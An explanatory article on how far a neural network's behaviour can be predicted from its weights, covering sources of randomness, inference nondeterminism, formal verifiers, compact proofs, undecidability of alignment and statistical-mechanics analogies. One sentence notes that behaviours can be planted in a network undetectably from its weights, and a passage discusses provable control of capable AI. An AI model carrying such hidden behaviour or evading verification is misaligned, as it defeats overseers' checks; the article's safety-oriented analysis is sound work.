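# Statistical and exact prediction of large neural networks' behaviour from their weights

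## Weights, behaviour and the places where chance enters

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a few simple operations. It takes in a list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or encoded text), multiplies and adds them in stages called layers, and returns another list of numbers. The multipliers, called weights, are set by training. Together with the architecture, which is how the operations are connected, they determine the function the network computes. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with the file can look up every weight, but nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do on every input it might receive. Physicists, machine-learning theorists and advocates of formal proof disagree about how much of that behaviour anyone can predict from the weights, and whether such predictions can ever be more than statistical.

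### A network small enough to compute by hand

A forward pass is one run of a network on one input. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a rule that repeats from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. Biases count as weights too. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

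The following network has one unit and two weights, 3 and 4:

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)

On the input (1, 1) the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so the output is 7. On the input (1, −1) the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, and ReLU turns it into 0. Repeating either calculation gives the same answer every time. A network with a trillion weights has a much longer calculation but no extra ingredient, and in that sense it is a deterministic function. (Computers round their results, and the order in which a chip adds numbers can alter the last digits, so the same weights may give slightly different outputs on different machines. Fixing the order of operations removes the difference.)

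The weights themselves usually come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and an update rule, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give as

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Suppose the correct output on (1, 1) is 5 and the loss is half the squared error. The small network outputs 7, so its loss is ½ × 2² = 2 and the gradient is (2, 2). With η = 0.1, the weights move from (3, 4) to (2.8, 3.8) and the output falls to 6.6. Further steps bring the weights towards (2, 3), where the output is 5 and the loss is zero. At each step, SGD applies the same rule with a gradient computed from a small random batch of examples.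 According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers of general-purpose models first run such training for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, then refine the result with smaller curated datasets and rewards for desirable outputs. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

### Four sources of probability

Since the function is deterministic, any probability in a statement about its behaviour must come from outside it. The source can be the inputs, the training run, the random sampling of a language model's words, or what the person making the prediction has not worked out.

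Chance can enter through the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is negative as often as it is positive, and f returns 0 half the time. The test error that machine-learning researchers want to minimise is a quantity of this type. Bahri and colleagues define it as the average loss on an input and correct answer drawn at random from a stated distribution. Somebody who calls an image classifier "only statistically predictable" in this sense might mean that it mislabels 2% of photographs from some source. This uncertainty lasts only until the photograph is known, because one forward pass then computes the classifier's label.

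Training brings in chance because developers draw the initial weights at random and shuffle the order of the data. When the two-weight network trains on the single example above, every update changes both weights by the same amount, so the initial difference between them remains. A run that starts at (3, 4) ends at (2, 3), while a run that starts at (7, 0) ends at (6, −1). Both fit the training example perfectly, but on the input (1, −1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 7.

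Large models vary in the same way, and how much depends heavily on what one measures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), repeated runs of a language model with 300 million weights reached nearly the same final loss, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, and almost as much when only the initial weights or only the data order varied. But in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly in their accuracy on standard tests when trained with different seeds (the numbers that start a random generator), even with the data order held fixed.

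Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found both patterns in one small, synthetic experiment, where the same training recipe produced models with similar losses but very different ability to generalise. They trained 278 small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on text statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the initial weights and data order between runs. The final losses fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model further to find the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities, with all four cities either in the Americas or outside them, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Loss was little help in finding the good runs, as only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised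 best.

Fairness researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individual (*Same Model, Different People*, 2026). *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that similar accuracy alone does not make two models interchangeable. If a credit model's behaviour is only statistically predictable, a bank that retrains it might therefore be able to forecast the new model's error rate and still not know what that model will predict for a particular applicant.

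A language model's forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This sampling is one reason general-purpose systems give inconsistent outputs on identical inputs, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a weakness. If a model assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", someone who knows all the weights can calculate those probabilities exactly but cannot predict which word will come next. The operator can remove this uncertainty by always taking the most probable token or by recording the random generator's seed.

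The last source of chance is the predictor's ignorance. *Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that tries to estimate what networks do by deduction from their weights, gives an example. A circuit takes 100 bits of input, but only the first ten affect its output, which leaves 1,024 cases that follow no pattern. According to ARC, someone with time to compute 512 of them should treat each of the others as a fifty-fifty chance. The outputs are all fixed, like the distant digits of π, so the probability describes only what the predictor has yet to compute.

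Probabilities of this type also depend on the rules of inference, so two estimators can give different answers from the same evidence. ARC imagines a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs. Its known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs that someone checks. An estimator that samples treats those inputs as representative and estimates the average as 1. ARC wants its own estimator to return 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, until there is a structural reason to extend the pattern to unchecked inputs.

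These distinctions narrow the dispute considerably. For someone who already has the weights, the randomness of training no longer matters, because the weights record its result. The software around the network chooses tokens at random, not the network itself, and inputs are random only until they arrive. If a network with known weights is "only statistically predictable" in any deep sense, it must be because no feasible computation can remove our ignorance of what it will do.

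### Three questions about one network

Whether that ignorance has been removed depends on the question. A person may want the network's output on one input, its average output over a distribution of inputs, or a statement about its output on every input in some set. Four versions of the small network, each of the form ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), show how little a person can infer about one of these answers from another. The averages in the table are over standard normal inputs, and the last column gives the largest output when x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

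| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) | Average output | Largest output on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 0 | 2.0 | 7 |
| (4, 3) | 7 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | 2.8 | 7 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 5 |

The networks with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same average, the same maximum and the same output on (1, 1), but they give different outputs on (1, −1). The output on (1, 1) and the maximum together don't determine the average, because (3, 4) and (7, 0) share both but have different averages. The networks with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same average but different maxima.

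The difference between an average and a statement about every input matters most when the worrying inputs are rare. With weights (3, 4) and standard normal inputs, the probability of an output above 25 is about one in 3.5 million. A tester who draws a thousand inputs will almost certainly see no such output, and will correctly report an average close to 2. Someone who wants a large output, however, can type in (4, 4) and get 28. With two weights, anyone can find such inputs by looking at the formula, but for large networks, checking a property on all inputs is in general computationally hard.

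### Vocabulary from physics

The argument that statistical knowledge is the right kind to seek uses terms from the physics of gases. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. A microscopic description would list the position and velocity of each one, while a macroscopic description gives a few quantities such as pressure and volume. Statistical mechanics connects the two using an ensemble, a probability distribution over microscopic states, and derives the macroscopic quantities as averages over it.

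The most important ensemble here is the Gibbs, or Boltzmann, distribution, which gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature. At low temperature, nearly all the probability is on the states of lowest energy, and it spreads out as the temperature rises. The same formula works for networks if the training loss replaces energy. In the example with one training case, weights (2, 3) have loss 0 and weights (3, 4) have loss 2. At T = 1, the second pair is exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as probable as the first. At T = 0.1, the ratio drops to about two in a billion. (For the probabilities to add up to 1, one must also confine the weights to a finite range or penalise large ones.) The temperature setting in language-model software enters a formula of the same form, but there the states are candidate tokens, and the setting affects only the final draw.

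The weights (6, −1) also have loss 0, so the Gibbs distribution makes them as likely as (2, 3) at every temperature, although the two networks disagree on (1, −1). An ensemble containing just these two networks, with equal probability, has an average output of 3.5 on (1, −1), which neither network produces. An ensemble average describes a population of networks. Using it to predict one member's behaviour requires showing that nearly all the members agree on the quantity being predicted.

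In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one particular network to estimate its mean output over random inputs. Physicists call this fixed-weight average a quenched average, and Wu and colleagues warn against confusing it with the annealed average over the choice of weights, which is more common in deep-learning theory. "Quenched" means frozen, but what is frozen varies between papers. Wu and colleagues freeze the weights, while Bahri and colleagues freeze the training data and let the weights fluctuate.

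*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches concepts in the two fields. The table below lists the main matches and notes where each is loose. The entry for frozen data comes from Bahri and colleagues.

| Neural network | Physical system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Energy | The loss depends on the dataset and changes when the training procedure does |
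| Weights | Microscopic state | Anyone with the file can read every weight exactly |
| Training data | Quenched disorder, such as fixed impurities in a material | Real data have structure that random impurities lack |
| Randomness of SGD | Temperature | The noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and varies with the weights |
| Very large number of weights | Thermodynamic limit, in which fluctuations vanish | Real networks are finite |

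This is an analogy, and Huang and Deng treat it as one. They write that the loss is not strictly an energy in the physicist's sense, and that SGD, as a noisy process, need not settle into a Gibbs distribution. The formula exp(−loss/T) defines an ensemble, but this does not establish that training draws networks from it.

### The disputed claim and its two opposites

The strongest form of the claim is that a large network is related to its weights as a gas is to its molecules. On this view, no feasible calculation can trace how billions of weights combine on every possible input, but none is needed, because the properties worth knowing are coarse and obey simple laws. Engineers, for example, build safe engines without following individual molecules. Nobody would ever have more than probabilities about the remaining detail.

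Simon and colleagues defend the constructive half of the disputed claim. They expect a "learning mechanics" that describes coarse aggregate statistics of training and favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. A theory that described everything would, they say, be like a map as large as the world. But the word "only" in the claim goes further than they do, because they also expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, to stand beside their theory as biology stands beside physics. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob, a former mathematician, expresses a related impatience with demands for proof. He recalls colleagues who rejected basic, experimentally confirmed facts of physics because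 no one had proved them rigorously, and he considers such perfectionism counterproductive.

Advocates of proof reply that an average is worthless against an adversary who chooses the input. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A proof covers every input, provided that someone has correctly specified what the system must never do. Yet they do not expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because they find the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They would instead use networks to discover algorithms that then run as ordinary, verified code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports progress on that plan: AI systems produced formally verified programs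 in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Both camps doubt that anyone will soon prove much about a large network as it stands, but they disagree about whether to deploy it anyway.

Anyone with a network's weights can already predict its output exactly for a single known input by running the network. This method can't cover all possible inputs because there are too many. Even 100 bits, which is less than a line of text, allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different inputs, and running the network on all of them at a billion forward passes per second would take about 40 trillion years.

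## Exact prediction and what it costs

Running a network on one known input takes little computation. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion per token, which takes a modern chip a fraction of a second. Predicting the output to the last digit also requires knowing how the computer rounds numbers and in what order it adds them.

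### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that sum to zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

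Graphics chips (GPUs) split the long sums in a language model's forward pass between many cores. Repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives the same bits. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that language models' outputs vary because of the order in which cores finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports that explanation, citing the order in which parallel threads execute as a cause.

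The lab attributes the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Someone who knew every request in the batch could reproduce the output exactly.

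The last digits matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and the two runs produced different text from that word on. The researchers ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In BF16, a common 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its answer length had one of about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. On another test, with 500 problems, the BF16 standard deviation in accuracy was only 1.04 points, which suggests that averages over many questions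 vary much less than individual answers.

Batch-invariant computation adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which removes the variation the server introduces into the output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs this way with a slowdown of about 61.5%, and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output forced its whole batch through slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%.

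Batch size is not the only thing that varies on a server, because the software also cuts long prompts into chunks and reuses stored intermediate results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete lists of next-token scores, bit for bit, under all these variations. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches in the default mode of vLLM, another server program, and in all 296 in its batch-invariant mode. With Gemma 3 4B in the batch-invariant mode, they matched in only 193 or 242, depending on the attention routine, and in none of 90 comparisons when the chunk size changed.

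Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but ran more slowly than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. They also gave a machine-checked proof that scheduling and batching cannot alter its scores, provided that the model and hardware stay the same and the compiler works correctly. The proof establishes that the scores are repeatable, but not that they are correct. Even so, their result suggests that rounding is an engineering problem that can be solved with some loss of speed, and it gives no reason to think that a network's output on a given input is inherently statistical.

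### A network as a set of linear pieces

No comparable fix exists for the number of possible inputs. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, anyone who only runs the model must try every input in the worst case, so a guarantee that takes less computation has to come from the weights.

Networks of ReLU units have a structure that helps. Each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off (it returns zero). Once someone fixes which units are on, no nonlinearity remains and the network reduces to a linear formula. The earlier example, ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), has two such pieces, which meet along the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. A network with two units,

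g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

has four. The last column of the table gives the largest output of each piece when x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

| Units that are on | Formula | Largest output on the square |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Only ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Only ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A linear formula is easy to maximise over a region with straight edges, so four short calculations prove that g never exceeds 2 on the square. But the number of pieces can double with each extra unit. A hundred units allow 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. All of these patterns can occur when the network has a hundred inputs, but fewer occur when it has only two. In that case, a single layer of a hundred units makes at most 5,051 pieces, because a hundred straight lines cannot cut a plane into more.

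In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so the difficulty is not specific to this method. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

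Exact prediction can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if "a or b or not c" holds, and 0 otherwise. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between, so subtracting it penalises values between 0 and 1. A network that adds up m clauses and subtracts the penalties outputs m only on inputs that satisfy every clause. Proving that its output stays below m therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

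NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a trained network may be much easier to analyse, but this isn't guaranteed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant certain behaviours in a network that nobody can efficiently find from its weights.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Practical verifiers avoid listing the pieces. Suppose someone wants to prove that g never exceeds 2.5 on the square. The simplest kind of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit returns something between 0 and 2, and the total is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The two units can't both return 2, because x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1, but the intervals don't record that the two sums share the same x₂.

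Linear bound propagation keeps it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never lies above the straight line z/2 + 1. Putting that line in place of both units gives

g(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

because x₂ cancels. Other verifiers preserve such dependencies with zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as all the points that one can reach from a centre by moving limited distances along a list of directions. A unit that stays on, or stays off, over the entire input set needs no approximation.

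The bound of 3 still exceeds 2.5, so the verifier branches. If the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is off, only the other unit contributes, and its straight line gives at most 2. If ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is on, the bound remains 3, so the verifier splits this case again on whether ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is on. The output is then exactly 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, neither of which exceeds 2, so the proof needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, good bounds may rule out most branches without further splitting. When they don't, the number of cases grows exponentially.

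### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compare them every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU, and adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to tighten the bounds. It solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

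The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, but most of the evidence comes from the smaller ones. A sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights accounted for 1,080 of the problems, while the image classifier with 138 million weights accounted for 18, some of which changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers were deliberately shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because transformers are difficult to verify. Each vision-transformer problem concerns changes of at most 1/255 to the pixel values of one image, so a proof does not apply to other images.

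Rounding causes trouble here too, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. An input very close to the boundary may violate the property in one and satisfy it in the other. For 2026 the organisers had all counterexamples checked with the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation. Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

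Researchers have verified only parts of small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds for attention in individual early layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the difference between parts of GPT-2 and the simpler stand-ins that researchers train to make its internal features readable. They considered versions of a sentence in which synonyms replace some of the words. In the layer they examined, they looked at the 20 features most active on the original sentence and could guarantee that a feature stays active in every version for only two or three of them. Current verifiers cannot track a set of inputs through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff defined a new set around the activations at each layer. Their bounds therefore do not combine into a guarantee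 from the prompt to the output.

### Shorter proofs from an explanation

A general-purpose verifier can work without information about the algorithm a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether using such information makes proofs about a network's performance shorter. They trained 151 very small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough that they could run every one, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

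The weights showed how the models solve the task. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The model then copies whichever number has the most weight.

Knowing this makes many inputs redundant. Take the sequence 12, 7, 50, 30, in which 50 is the maximum and 30 comes last, where the network produces its answer. Attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers cannot distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. If the network answers correctly on all sequences made of 50, 30 and 12, and on all those made of 50, 30 and 7, it must also be correct on the original sequence. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power. Further approximations removed the cubic step but weakened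 the guarantee. The table gives averages over the 151 models from Gross and colleagues.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the reduced sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation throughout | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

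The averaging refinement addresses a common cause of loose lower bounds. Suppose a score has the form f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound without trying every triple (x, y, z), but the bound is too low when the two minima use different values of y. If g depends mostly on y, one can subtract its average over z from g and add it to f. The remainder of g is small, so using different values of y then loosens the bound only slightly.

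All these figures are proven facts about an average. A network's accuracy over a distribution is a statistical quantity, but someone with the weights can prove a lower bound on it. The effort this takes depends on how well they understand the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test interpretations, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

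Noise stopped Gross and colleagues from going further. They could describe each weight matrix as a simple pattern plus a small remainder. The remainders have little effect in practice when the network multiplies its matrices together, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine unless it includes a reason to rule that out. With a cruder bound on the remainders, some of the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short reason exists, and they suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. Their transformer had one layer, and errors have more chances to compound in networks with more layers.

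### Undecidability and irreducibility

Some writers argue that prediction fails for a more fundamental reason than the amount of computation required. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop (the halting problem). Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a chosen standard.

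*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose someone had a checker for a property such as "behaves safely", and that some program q has the property while a program that never answers lacks it. To learn whether a program M halts on input w, they could write a new program that runs M on w and then behaves exactly like q. If M halts, the new program has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

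This construction needs a program that can run M for as long as M takes. A forward pass cannot do that, because it has a fixed number of layers and ends after a known number of operations. A model with a limited context length also has a finite number of inputs, so a program could decide any property of its outputs by running the model on every input. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but a property is undecidable only if no program could decide it in any amount of time. Even for unrestricted programs, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) warns against reading Rice's theorem as a statement about every particular case. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program has a given property.

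The argument is much stronger for a model that runs in a loop, such as an agent that writes notes to a file and reads them at its next step. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. A network can store such a table, including that of a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape. If the agent's memory is unlimited, the same fixed weights can therefore carry out any computation, and no algorithm could determine, for every possible starting content of the memory, whether the agent will ever take a given action.

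Real memory is finite, which makes the question decidable again in principle. A deterministic system with finite memory and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so one could run it until it does. This is impractical because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states. Agents also receive messages, web pages and the results of their own actions, and the weights don't specify what these will be.

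Melo and colleagues recommend architectures that are guaranteed to halt. This helps, but some questions about a program's behaviour remain undecidable if its inputs are unlimited. For example, a program could take a number n, run M for n steps, and answer 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It halts on every input, but determining whether it ever answers 1 is the halting problem for M. A developer who wants such questions to be decidable has to limit the inputs and memory as well as the running time.

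Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is a less absolute obstacle. Some processes may have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to carry out every step. A related result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n², where n is the size of the input. Irreducibility hardly matters for a single forward pass, because running the network takes little computation. But an exact forecast of an agent that works for weeks might require fully simulating the agent and everything it interacts with.

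Yet a process can be irreducible in its details and still have properties that anyone can establish in advance. If a program performs a complicated calculation that produces a whole number and then doubles it, anyone can tell without running the program that the answer is even. Similarly, a payment system that rejects every transfer above £100 limits what an agent can spend in one transfer, even if nobody can predict what the agent will try to buy.

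## The argument from statistical mechanics

Statistical mechanics gives a general reason why a system can be predictable as a whole although nobody can follow its parts. Applied to neural networks, the argument has four premises:

1. Size: a large network has a very large number of interacting parts.
2. Concentration: in such a system, large-scale quantities stay close to their averages.
3. Known distribution: researchers know the distribution of trained weights well enough to compute those averages.
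4. Typicality: the network at hand is a typical draw from that distribution.

The conclusion is that the network's large-scale behaviour is predictable and its details are not.

A model with billions of weights clearly has many parts, but this helps only if the argument's other premises hold. Mathematicians have proved that some quantities concentrate in infinitely wide networks, and experiments that repeat the same training many times show how far this extends to real networks. The Gibbs distribution is the usual candidate for the distribution of trained weights, but whether SGD produces it has to be measured. Repeated training is also evidence about typicality, because it shows how much one network can differ from others trained the same way.

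The premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that the details cannot be predicted. Even this holds only for someone who knows the training recipe but not the weights, since anyone with the weights can compute the output on any known input with a forward pass. The second half, that the details are not worth predicting, needs a separate argument about what coarse quantities leave out.

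### When large sums become predictable

The simplest case of concentration is a sum of independent random terms. Suppose there are N terms, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has mean N. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent terms add, so the sum has variance N and standard deviation √N. The relative fluctuation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, √N/N = 1/√N.

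Even slight dependence between the terms changes this result. If every pair has correlation ρ, the relative fluctuation is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which never falls below √ρ. The table compares independent terms with terms whose correlation is only 0.01.

| Number of terms | Relative fluctuation, independent terms | Relative fluctuation, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
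| 10 billion | 0.001% | 10% |
| 10²² | 0.000000001% | 10% |

With this correlation, ten billion terms are no more predictable than a hundred independent ones.

A single dominant term has a similar effect. If we add one term with mean N and standard deviation N to the N independent terms, the total has mean 2N and a standard deviation just above N, so its relative fluctuation is about 50% however large N is.

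Both problems may arise in trained networks. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the same loss, so they don't vary independently. Huang and Deng note that early arguments comparing a network's loss to the energy of a disordered magnet assumed independent variables, and that nobody has verified this assumption for practical architectures. They also describe measurements of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which show that a trained network's loss curves strongly in a few directions and is almost flat in most others. SGD tends to move along those few directions. There may therefore be far fewer independent terms than weights.

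### The average over networks and the average of one network

Concentration also requires an average that is large compared with the fluctuations around it. In the untrained networks that Wu and colleagues study, each weight is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. A weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive, so the ensemble average of the output is zero. One network's mean output over random inputs, the fixed-weight average, is usually not zero. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and their choice of scale, this average varies from network to network with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Making the network wider doesn't reduce that figure, because the positive and negative terms in the last sum cancel on average and leave only the fluctuation.

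Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its spread over the ensemble becomes negligible compared with its mean as the system grows. One calculation then gives its approximate value for nearly every large member of the ensemble, without using individual weights. The average squared activity of a layer is self-averaging but the mean output is not, so predicting the mean output of a particular network requires its weights or a measurement.

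The words "quenched" and "annealed" come from the theory of spin glasses, alloys in which magnetic atoms sit at fixed, random positions while their magnetic directions, called spins, can change. For one sample of alloy, physicists add up exp(−E/T) over all arrangements of the spins to get the partition function, Z, where E is the energy of an arrangement and T is the temperature. The logarithm of Z determines measurable quantities such as the mean energy. To describe a typical sample, physicists take the logarithm of Z for each sample and then average the results, which gives the quenched average. The annealed average, which is usually easier to calculate, is the logarithm of the average Z.

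The two can differ greatly because a few samples with a very large Z dominate the annealed average. If half the samples have Z = e¹⁰ and half have Z = e²⁰, the average logarithm is 15, but the logarithm of the average is 19.3.

Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, apply this theory to networks whose weights are frozen. The input takes the place of the spins, and the output takes the place of the energy. Their purpose is to find out which inputs produce unusually large negative outputs, a question related to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that greatly change the output. Their simplest case is a network with no hidden layer, whose output is a weighted sum of N inputs. They draw the weights h from a standard normal distribution, and the inputs also have a bell-curve distribution before the energy term favours some of them over others. With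 β = 1/T, one network has

Z = exp(β²|h|²/2)

where |h|² is the sum of the squared weights. This sum is N on average, so

quenched average = average of log Z = Nβ²/2

annealed average = log of average Z = −(N/2) log(1 − β²)

For N = 100 and β = 0.9, the quenched average is 40.5 and the annealed average is 83. Z is roughly e⁴⁰ for a typical network, but its average over networks is e⁸³, more than 10¹⁸ times larger. At β = 1 the average becomes infinite, although Z is still finite for every individual network.

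The same example shows that not every quantity is self-averaging. The relative fluctuation of |h|², and so of log Z, is √(2/N), which is 14% for 100 weights and 1.4% for 10,000. Log Z is therefore self-averaging, but Z varies more between networks as N grows.

With hidden layers, the logarithm is much harder to average directly. Winer and Hanin use the replica trick, which averages powers of Z instead and recovers the average of log Z from

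(1/n) × log(average of Zⁿ)

as n shrinks to zero. In the simple example, the logarithm of the average of Zⁿ is −(N/2) log(1 − nβ²). Dividing by n and letting n go to zero gives Nβ²/2, the correct quenched average.

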